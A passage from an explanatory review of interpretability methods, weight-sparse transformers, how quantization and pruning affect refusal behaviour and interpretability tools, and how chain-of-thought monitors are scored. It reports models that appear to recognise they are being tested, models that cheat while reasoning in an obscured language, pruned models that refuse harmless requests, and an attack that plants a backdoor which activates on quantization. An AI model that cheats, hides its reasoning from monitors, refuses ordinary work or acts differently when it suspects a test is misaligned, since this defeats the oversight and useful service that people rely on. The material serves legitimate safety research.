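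The researchers also changed the model's activations directly, which gives stronger evidence than a plausible list of words. They asked the model to think of a sport and found "Soccer" in the lens just before it answered. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

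In a further test, the researchers split each concept's full representation into a part that a few lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Swapping the first part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, even though both changes were scaled to the same size. So the model's reports on a concept depend mostly on a small part of its representation.

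This could help check alignment. During safety evaluations, the lens sometimes produced "fake" or "fictional" when the model's answer did not mention that it might be in a test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens produced "secretly" and "trick".

The result is the clearest evidence here against the assumption that people can read a network only through its neurons. The model keeps its superposition and all of its capability, and the lens needs only 1,000 prompts instead of billions of tokens. But the part of an activation that the lens can express never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The model still wrote fluently and made many routine inferences when that part was suppressed. The basic lens also finds only concepts with single-token names, and its readings are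 mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It can list the concepts a model has ready, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at them.

### Building a model to be readable

The other approach is to change the model so that its own parts are easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2022 with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), a replacement for the nonlinear function in the MLP. SoLU multiplies each entry of its input by that entry's softmax value, so (4, 1, 1) becomes about (3.6, 0.05, 0.05). Because small entries shrink to almost nothing, it is less useful for the model to spread a feature thinly over many neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that SoLU increased the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text.

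If superposition helps a network of fixed size, that result looks too good. Either the extra features contributed little, or the network still represented them in some other way. Elhage and colleagues suspected the latter. They thought many features essential to the model's predictions still did not line up with neurons, and were arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. A researcher who looked only at the interpretable neurons could easily believe they had understood everything. When interpretability seems to improve with no loss elsewhere, the measure may therefore cover only the part that improved.

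### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead, by training transformers in which almost all weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, so spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections.

After every update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts out dense and loses connections gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A milder rule also sets three-quarters of the activations to zero at each point where the model computes them. Most of the models had eight layers and handled 256 tokens at a time, and they learned only from Python code.

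To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with a choice between two next tokens. One asks whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that was still good enough, in the following way:

1. Give every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) a switch.
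2. Replace each switched-off node's activation with its average over the training data, so that it carries no information about the current text.
3. Train the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for every node left on.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the loss on the task is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, and count the connections that remain.

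The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted the training data about equally well. Comparing models of equal capability avoids the problem that a smaller ordinary model might be just as readable. The researchers also checked that the circuits were necessary. When they switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

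Some circuits are small enough to describe in full. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the model, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double. Each of the three circuits the team studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's time to understand.

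Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so the signal should get weaker as the list gets longer. From this, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar capability failed in the same way. The correct prediction matters more than the circuit's size, because the researchers had not used these failures to find the explanation.

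### The price of sparsity

When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and made more of them zero, the circuits got smaller but the model's predictions got worse, as superposition predicts. When they instead kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model wider, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved. A wider model has more possible connections, and each neuron uses fewer of them. Increasing a model's size can therefore improve both capability and interpretability, and the argument that one must be sacrificed for the other assumes a fixed size.

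A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as a dense model of comparable capability. In Leike's terms, even the lower figure is a tax of 9,900%, and he thinks 10% might be prohibitive for a commercial product.

Much of this overhead comes from the chips. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in everything else. Scattered nonzero weights do not form solid blocks, so the fast units spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero. In the earlier example, giving each feature its own entry required about 2,400 times as many weights. Most of those could be zero, so the useful calculation could grow much less, but current hardware would still process the zeros.

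Gao and colleagues think some of the waste could be avoided, since many neurons stop working during training and the training program still keeps dense records for weights that are zero. But they do not expect any chip to make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because routing each weight individually takes up wiring that a dense design doesn't need. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the expense of training a "terrible cost" and accepts the drawback of having to pretrain a special model in order to get clean circuits.

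### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models may still help explain dense ones, even if they cannot replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with "bridges" between the two at every attention and MLP block. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The training objective rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for making the same predictions as the dense model.

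A researcher can then find a circuit in the sparse model, change one node, and carry the change over to the dense model. In one test, the team switched the node for quotation mark type from double to single, and the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, also had the expected effect, but it was weaker. Both tests used a dense model with just four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

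They suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important subjects, such as deception or refusal, to save compute. They would also like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and search them for patterns that might recur in larger systems. With current methods, training a readable model at that level would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training GPT-3 did.

### Are the small circuits real?

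The 16-fold figure depends on the method for finding circuits, and that method has a weakness. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse and dense models on short stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Circuits were smaller in the sparse models on two tasks, but only in some of the sparse models on a third. He then asked whether the circuits accurately described what the models did.

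Drori tested the search on a nonsensical task, asking for a circuit that would follow a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took around 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger, but there was no reason to expect the model to contain one at all. The search can apparently build a new mechanism out of the model's parts by switching off enough nodes.

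A second test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A circuit can get this right by matching the pronoun to the gender of the first name, or to the opposite of the second name's gender. Both rules work when the names differ in gender, and Drori ran his search only on such sentences. The full model also gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first rule. Many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender.

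Drori blames the search, not sparse training. His version also differed from OpenAI's in setting switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits and, he suspects, less faithful ones. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were necessary, which is some evidence that the circuits are faithful, but they accept that these do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. The factor of 16 will not be a firm measure of the gain until someone repeats the comparison with a better search.

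### Can people explain single weights?

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not search for circuits but asked whether a single nonzero weight has a describable role across all the text a model normally handles, regardless of task.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short computer rules for when the weight matters, for example "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied:

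recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.00004, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover almost nothing; if it recovers much, the rule is incomplete. If it recovers 0.05, the rule's score is 0.9, the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.05. A weight passes if its rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

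The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rule, on new text, and reliably across ten more samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI's) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

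The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which matches none of these columns. The strictest column supports a smaller claim but shows a clearer difference between sparse and dense models. The two short-story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data, and the gap between them is more than sixfold. But they may differ in capability, so this test does not show how much readability a developer gains at a given level of performance.

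Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description, partly because the rules mostly cover one or two neighbouring words and cannot easily express a condition such as "inside an unfinished quotation". The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule that describes when a weight matters still leaves its contribution unexplained.

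### Beyond small models

All the sparse models in these experiments are tiny. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and their tasks only require the model to choose between two Python tokens. Even within those tasks, circuit size made a difference. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that a researcher might find the circuit without knowing the task in advance, while the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283.

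Gao and colleagues expect the circuit for a behaviour such as deceiving a user to be extremely large, even if the method works as they hope. People would probably need other AI systems to make sense of it, and would have to trust those systems' explanations. Gao and colleagues also consider a worse possibility, that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Extra compute could then make the connections sparser without making the behaviour easier to understand.

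## What compressing a model does to its safety behaviour and to the tools that read it

The most readable models need far more compute than ordinary ones, but most developers want a finished model to need less, which they can achieve by compressing it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights or whole layers. Both usually happen after alignment training, and often after safety testing. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on phones and laptops are mostly 4-bit copies of the models that developers evaluated. Third parties often make these copies with a single command, and usually check only that the copies are still capable.

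### How quantization and pruning work

The simplest kind of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse scale. For a group of weights w and a budget of b bits, Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, gives a rule that amounts to

s = (largest absolute weight) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

ŵ = s · round(w / s)

The computer stores the whole number round(w / s) for each weight and one value of s for the group. With 4 bits, the divisor is 7. Take four weights whose largest is 0.70, so that s is 0.1:

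| Original weight | Stored number | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.34 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.04 |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| −0.46 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.04 |

The stored numbers take 16 bits in total, compared with 64 for the originals. The default format in Kaya's study also stores a scale and an offset for every 64 weights, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

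Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to choose the rounded values so that the layers' outputs change less. GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, comes in sizes such as Q4_K_M (about 5 bits per weight) and Q2_K (the smallest).

Pruning needs a way to decide which weights matter least. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones. Another common method, Wanda, also considers how strongly each weight's input is active. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give its score as

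score = |weight| × (size of its input over a sample of text)

A weight of 0.04 with an input of size 50 scores 2.0, while a weight of 0.46 with an input of size 2 scores 0.92, so Wanda removes the larger weight first. Both methods leave zeros scattered through the matrices, which gives little speedup on ordinary chips. Depth pruning deletes whole layers, so the model needs less memory and does less computation per token.

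### How a small error can flip a refusal

Suppose the four weights above compute the gap between the scores of two possible first tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". If the gap is positive, the model refuses. For a borderline request with activations of 2, 2, 3 and 3, the gap is

1.40 − 0.68 + 0.72 − 1.38 = 0.06

and after rounding it is

1.40 − 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.50 = −0.10

A model that always picks the highest-scoring token now begins with "Sure". For a clearly harmful request with activations of 4, 2, 3 and 1, the gap only falls from 2.38 to 2.30, and the model still refuses. Kaya cites work by Razan and Shivam that found this pattern in real models, where the refusals that failed were those that had been weakest in the original model. The first token matters a great deal because whether a model refuses depends mostly on how its reply begins.

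Developers usually check a compressed model by its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token on ordinary text. In the borderline case, the probability of "Sorry" falls from 51.5% to 47.5%, which adds 0.08 to the loss on one token. If nothing else changed in a text of 1,000 tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.00008 and perplexity by 0.008%. The usual test texts, such as Wikipedia articles, also contain hardly any refusals.

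A rounding error can just as well turn compliance into refusal. If the errors push borderline requests in both directions, many answers change but the overall refusal rate does not. When Kaya tested 8-bit copies of three small chat models, a judge model changed its verdict on 3–10% of the replies, but the share of harmful replies did not change significantly. Individual examples of broken refusals are therefore poor evidence of how compression affects safety, and the better studies compare rates.

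### Copies that keep their quality and stop refusing

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a developer can skip safety tests when a compressed model's answers are still good. The study covered six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in several GGUF sizes, plus 11 GPTQ and AWQ copies at 4 bits, for 51 combinations in all. Kadadekar looked for copies whose quality score had fallen by no more than 2 points but whose refusal rate on harmful requests had fallen by at least 10 points.

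Nine copies met both conditions, including 7 of the 11 GPTQ and AWQ copies. A tenth narrowly failed the condition on quality. The table shows some of the nine, with changes in percentage points. BERTScore measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text.

| Model and format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
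| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Rounding is unlikely to have made the smallest Llama model eight points better, so part of the result may reflect how rough the quality measures are. But developers use such measures to approve compressed models. Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways, and every pairing correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. There was therefore no simple correction, since a rule that worked for one model family would have misled a developer about another.

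A language model judged the safety of the answers. A second, stronger model relabelled 11,470 of them and agreed with the first on 90%. All ten copies rated dangerous were still rated dangerous under its labels. No human labels confirmed this, and every prompt was a single message in English.

Kadadekar also observed that the dangerous copies began their refusals in more varied ways than the originals, and used this to build a warning test that takes little compute. The test flagged all ten dangerous copies and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low risk. Because the test's weights and cut-offs came from the same 45 copies, a developer would have to recalibrate it before relying on it elsewhere.

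### Is it the rounding or just the disturbance?

Quantization might disturb refusal no more than any other change to billions of weights would. To test this, Kaya compared 4-bit rounding with other errors of the same size in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using tests registered in advance.

Compression changed the safety behaviour of two of the three models, in opposite directions. When the researcher supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote its own opening in response to jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals), compression reduced its compliance from 45.0% to 34.8%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

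Llama's copy had not become better at recognising harm. It also refused harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks 5.7 percentage points more often, though this comparison was exploratory.

Kaya then took the real rounding error E for each weight matrix W and built models with fake errors. Kaya shuffled E within each group of 64 weights in one set of models, and replaced it with random noise of the same size in another. Another model used W − E, which reverses every error. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

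| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, own opening |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six random errors of the same size (average) | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

So the random errors nearly cancelled out on average, and reversing the real error reversed the estimated effect. The effect grew roughly in proportion as Kaya scaled the error from half to double its original size. At half size, Llama's average loss on the original model's harmless replies rose by only 0.005, a 0.5% rise in perplexity, but the model complied 5.8 points less often. A developer who checked only perplexity would probably miss the drop in compliance.

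The result is less clear for Llama than for Qwen. The three shuffled errors lowered Llama's compliance by 4.8 points on average, about half the real effect, while the noise raised it slightly. Six random errors give only a rough idea of what an arbitrary disturbance does. The size of the Qwen effect is also uncertain. Based on the researcher's own labels, it is 19.4 points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 33.

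### Why the audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya reach different results even for the same model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Kadadekar found that its AWQ and GPTQ copies refused harmful requests 21–23 percentage points less often. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ copy showed no significant change and the GPTQ copy complied slightly less. They used different prompts and software, and two copies labelled "AWQ" can have different rounding errors. If refusal depends on those errors, as Kaya's results suggest, the two copies can behave differently.

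Kadadekar and Kaya agree more closely on Q4_K_M. In this format, Kadadekar's judge measured no change of more than 3 points in any of the six models' refusal rates, and Kaya found no significant change in the two models tested. More bits do not explain this, because another format with the same 5 bits per weight made Qwen2.5-3B continue harmful replies more often. Kadadekar's full safety protocol still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies, so the format is not safe by default.

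How heavily a model is compressed also matters. In Kadadekar's study, refusal changed by less than 3 points in the 5-, 6- and 8-bit copies, but by up to 16 points in the smallest GGUF format. Refusal also fell less in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral than in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but these models come from different families, so size may not be the reason. Kaya describes an audit of 66 quantized models in which Kharinaev and colleagues found no method that was consistently the safest.

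The simplest precaution is to compare each copy with its original. Kaya also recommends 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit copy changed significantly. That uses 8.5 bits per weight instead of 4.5, which gives up about a third of the memory saved by compressing the 16-bit original. None of this evidence covers frontier models, and it can't rule out deliberate harm. Egashira and colleagues, whom both papers cite, showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it.

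### Deleting layers

Depth pruning does much more damage to capability. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2–1.7 billion parameters. The share of unsafe prompts the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. Their scores fell to at most 7% of the original in mathematics and at most 5% in calling other software.

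Any quality check would catch a collapse like that. The collapse also makes the drop in refusal harder to interpret, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases and did not judge whether the other replies were harmful. A badly damaged model may write nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor any help to anyone.

Developers repair pruned models with a short round of fine-tuning called healing. In this experiment, the unpruned model generated the training answers. Healing with a million tokens, spread evenly over six types of data, restored safety scores to 96–104% of their original level. Mathematics scores recovered to only 15–38% of their original level, and to 29–58% with 4.48 million tokens. Refusal was much easier to restore than mathematical reasoning, at least on tests that resembled the healing data.

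The safety score averages the share of unsafe prompts a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, so it can hide a large change in behaviour if one share falls while the other rises. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also far too many harmless ones (51%), for a score of 0.73. After a healing run that included no safety data, it refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, for a score of 0.72.

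### Removing weights to make a model safer

Pruning can also increase refusal if the developer chooses which weights to remove with that aim. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for weights that contribute more to a model's unsafe answers than to its safe ones, and removed about 3% of all weights in several steps. The title refers to the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks, or "tickets", that can do a task without the rest. The table shows each model before and after pruning, with usefulness scored out of 10.

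| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.2 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7 → 3.8 | 21.0 → 41.0 | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2 → 4.3 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8 → 3.8 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |

The pruned model loses almost a point out of ten in usefulness and refuses nearly half of all harmless requests, so Si and colleagues understate the loss when they call it minimal. Still, the choice of which weights to prune clearly matters. When they pruned the same share evenly across Mistral-7B in a single step, usefulness fell to 2.70 and 11.2% of answers were still unsafe.

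The method needs little compute compared with other alignment training. A simpler version of the search took 455 seconds and cut Mistral-7B's unsafe answers to 1.7%. It needed 18 gigabytes of memory, half as much as the fine-tuning method used for comparison. The pruned model took as long to generate answers as before, so the only efficiency gain here is in the compute needed to improve safety.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that far fewer weights can matter. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, removing 0.0005–0.001% of the weights sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests under jailbreaks. That is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the smallest model. Removing random weights of similar magnitude did not have this effect.

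Weights identified from one kind of harm also affected others. For example, removing the weights involved in writing malware also reduced hate speech. The researchers could not isolate factual knowledge in the same way, which suggests that compliance with harmful requests depends on an unusually small set of weights.

Alignment training seems to be part of the reason. In aligned models, removing the weights reduced harm with little loss of other abilities, while the versions from before alignment usually lost more ability for the same reduction. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, the separation appeared gradually and grew most after training on human preferences. This evidence is correlational, because later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind.

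The finding suggests that alignment training adds more than a thin layer of refusals and also reorganises the model beneath it. Some danger may remain, since the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful behaviour. They also became overcautious, for instance refusing more harmless questions about finance, and lost some ability to follow instructions.

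### Adding safety to the compression objective

Ordinary compression methods try to reproduce the original model's outputs, with no special weight on refusals. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change the objective. They start from the fact that many different roundings use the same number of bits. Before rounding a layer's weights W, their method multiplies them by a matrix T and multiplies the layer's input X by the inverse of T:

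WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

The product is the same, but the numbers that the computer rounds are different, and so are the errors. The method searches for the T that minimises

loss = KL( chat ‖ quantized ) − α · KL( base ‖ quantized )

KL measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The first term keeps the quantized model close to the original chat model. The second pushes it away from the base model, which has not had alignment training. The second term covers only the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models disagree most, to focus on what alignment changed. α is 0.75.

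They quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harder than quantizing weights alone. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Perplexity | General accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16 bits | 6.14 | 67.2 | 50.3 |
| Chat model, 16 bits | 7.23 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| 4 bits, simple rounding | 118.39 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| 4 bits, best standard method | 8.29 | 65.3 | 57.5 |
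| 4 bits, with safety term | 8.41 | 65.5 | 60.1 |

The safety term recovered about half of the 5.1 points that the best standard method had lost, without reducing general accuracy. Safety gains were smaller on other models. Llama 2 7B gained 0.8 points of safety but lost 1.1 of general accuracy, and Qwen2 7B gained 0.3 but lost 0.6. Quantizing Llama 2 7B with the safety term took 26 minutes on one chip instead of 22, and the finished model runs no more slowly.

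The safety score comes from SafetyBench, which tests whether a model answers questions about safety correctly, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Simple rounding ruined both general accuracy and the safety score, so the score partly measures capability, as Ren and colleagues found for many safety benchmarks. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the method would have prevented the drops in refusal that Kadadekar found.

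The objective can also reward a quantized model for refusing more often than the original chat model. Suppose the chat model opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time and the base model 10% of the time, with "Sure" as the only alternative. At α = 0.75, a quantized model that matches the chat model exactly has a loss of −1.32, but one that says "Sorry" 95% of the time has a lower loss, −1.76. The method can adjust only T, which may limit this effect in practice, but testing the quantized model on harmless requests would show whether it does.

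An alternative called Q-resafe repairs a model after quantization. Wee and colleagues object that it needs extra curated data and works only on weights, so the developer misses out on the savings from quantizing activations.

### Do the interpretability tools survive?

Compression also changes the activations that interpretability tools read. This matters most for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because a full set is expensive to train. SAEs represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary. If every compressed copy of a model needed its own set of SAEs, few developers would pay to train them.

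Gupte and colleagues used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, then applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the original models. These worked nearly as well as new SAEs trained on the pruned models. In one layer of Gemma, the original SAE preserved the attention output's effect on the model's predictions slightly better than the new one, scoring 0.85 against 0.82. Pruning the original SAE itself by a quarter also gave results comparable to a new SAE. These results suggest that a developer could reuse an SAE on a pruned model with almost no extra training.

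Duan tracked individual features and reached a less reassuring conclusion. The study used the same SAE on the original and quantized models, ran both on the same text, and measured the correlation between each feature's activations in the two models. A feature "survived" if the correlation exceeded 0.9. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived (%) |
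|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1 |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3 |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3 |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7 |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4 |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved, but almost a fifth of the features no longer matched well. At 6 bits, perplexity was only 4% worse, but half of the features failed the test. At 4 bits, perplexity is clearly worse too, so the mismatch between perplexity and feature damage lies in the middle of the range. Duan used simple rounding with one scale for each row of weights. Formats with a separate scale for every 64 weights may do less damage at the same bit width.

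The two studies measure different things. An SAE can still reconstruct activations well on average when many of its features respond to somewhat different tokens than before. Pruning can change features as well as quantization can. When Duan pruned about 16% of Gemma's weights by magnitude, only 39% of the features survived. A researcher who wants a general picture of a compressed model can probably reuse the original SAE, but one who relies on a single feature, such as one that responds to deception, has to check that feature.

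Features with higher peak activations are safer to rely on. At 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Most of the failures were partial, and no feature at 6 bits fell below a correlation of 0.5.

Compression may affect circuits and features differently. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compressed the image-processing parts of models that answer questions about pictures. They conclude that pruning mostly preserves circuits but rotates the features, while 4-bit quantization does the reverse. In the model BLIP-VQA, the directions of shared features had an average similarity to the originals of 0.69 after quantization and 0.10 after pruning, where 1 means identical.

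The evidence on circuits is more mixed. Quantization preserved slightly more of the 25 most important components than pruning did, but changed their order of importance more. Pruning did much better only on the 25 least important components, which a researcher would usually leave out of a circuit.

Even a tool that survives compression may no longer predict behaviour. Earlier research found a single direction in the activations that controls refusal. In Kadadekar's GPTQ and AWQ copies, that direction stayed almost the same, with a similarity above 0.97, even in copies that had largely stopped refusing, so a compressed model can apparently detect a harmful request without refusing it. Kaya found that quantization moved activations along this direction as expected in both affected models, but also in copies whose behaviour had not changed.

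*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a model's recognition of danger separately from its response. It uses the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is ready to output, to check whether words about risk and refusal appear more often for dangerous prompts than for harmless ones that sound alarming. The test reads the model's state just before it starts to answer, so it needs one pass per prompt and no judge to score the answers. Running it on a model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, alongside an ordinary test of the model's answers, could show whether quantization had damaged the recognition or only the response.

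Compression does less damage to the explanations that models write about their own answers. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters before and after quantization to 4 or 8 bits. The quality of the explanations fell by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. One test of faithfulness put a biasing hint in the prompt and checked whether the explanation mentioned it.

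The larger models stayed more faithful than the smaller ones, but no quantization method was best for accuracy, quality and faithfulness together. The results were irregular, with some 4-bit copies scoring higher than their originals. The 48 people who rated a sample of the explanations noticed a bigger difference, and their ratings for coherence and trustworthiness fell by up to 8.5%. A language model's ratings of the explanations did not track the human ones, so developers cannot easily automate this check.

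## Shorter written reasoning and how well it can be monitored

Compression reduces the compute needed to generate each token. Developers can also save compute by training a reasoning model to write fewer tokens, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought then has less information to work with.

### How training shortens a chain of thought

Every token of reasoning takes another pass through the model, and the chip must keep its attention keys and values in memory until the answer is finished. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and needs 6,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer. The user waits 63 seconds for the full answer. If training cuts the reasoning by 60%, the wait falls to 27 seconds, and the chip is free for other users sooner.

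Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three training methods in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. All three use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but they encourage shorter reasoning in different ways.

ThinkPrune sets a token limit and cuts off any response that exceeds it, so an answer that comes too late counts as wrong. A response that already fits within the limit gains nothing by getting shorter. L1 adds a target to the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and subtracts a penalty for missing it in either direction. The third method, a group length penalty (GLP), compares several responses to the same problem:

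reward = correct + β · ℓ

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets how much length matters. For a right answer, ℓ equals λ. For a wrong answer, ℓ is the lower of λ and zero. With β at 0.2, three right answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens get rewards of 1.10, 1.05 and 0.90. If the shortest were wrong, its reward would be 0, so the model gets no bonus for a quick wrong guess.

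GLP adapts to each problem because it compares a response's length only with those of other responses to the same problem. The pressure to shorten responses never stops, because some response in the group is always the longest. Other adaptive methods set a length budget according to difficulty (DAST and LASER) or compare each response with the shortest correct one found so far (HAPO).

Researchers worry that training models to write shorter reasoning removes steps a monitor needs. The earlier evidence that Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe is mixed. MacDermott and colleagues found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though their models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a length penalty reduced monitorability, but they tested it only on toy tasks.

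### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a suite of 13 evaluations that many later studies draw on. Its metric is called g-mean², which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, give in its simplest form:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 responses. A monitor reads the chains of thought, flags 40 of the 50, and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 honest ones. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything would be right 95% of the time but score 0.

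OpenAI uses three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
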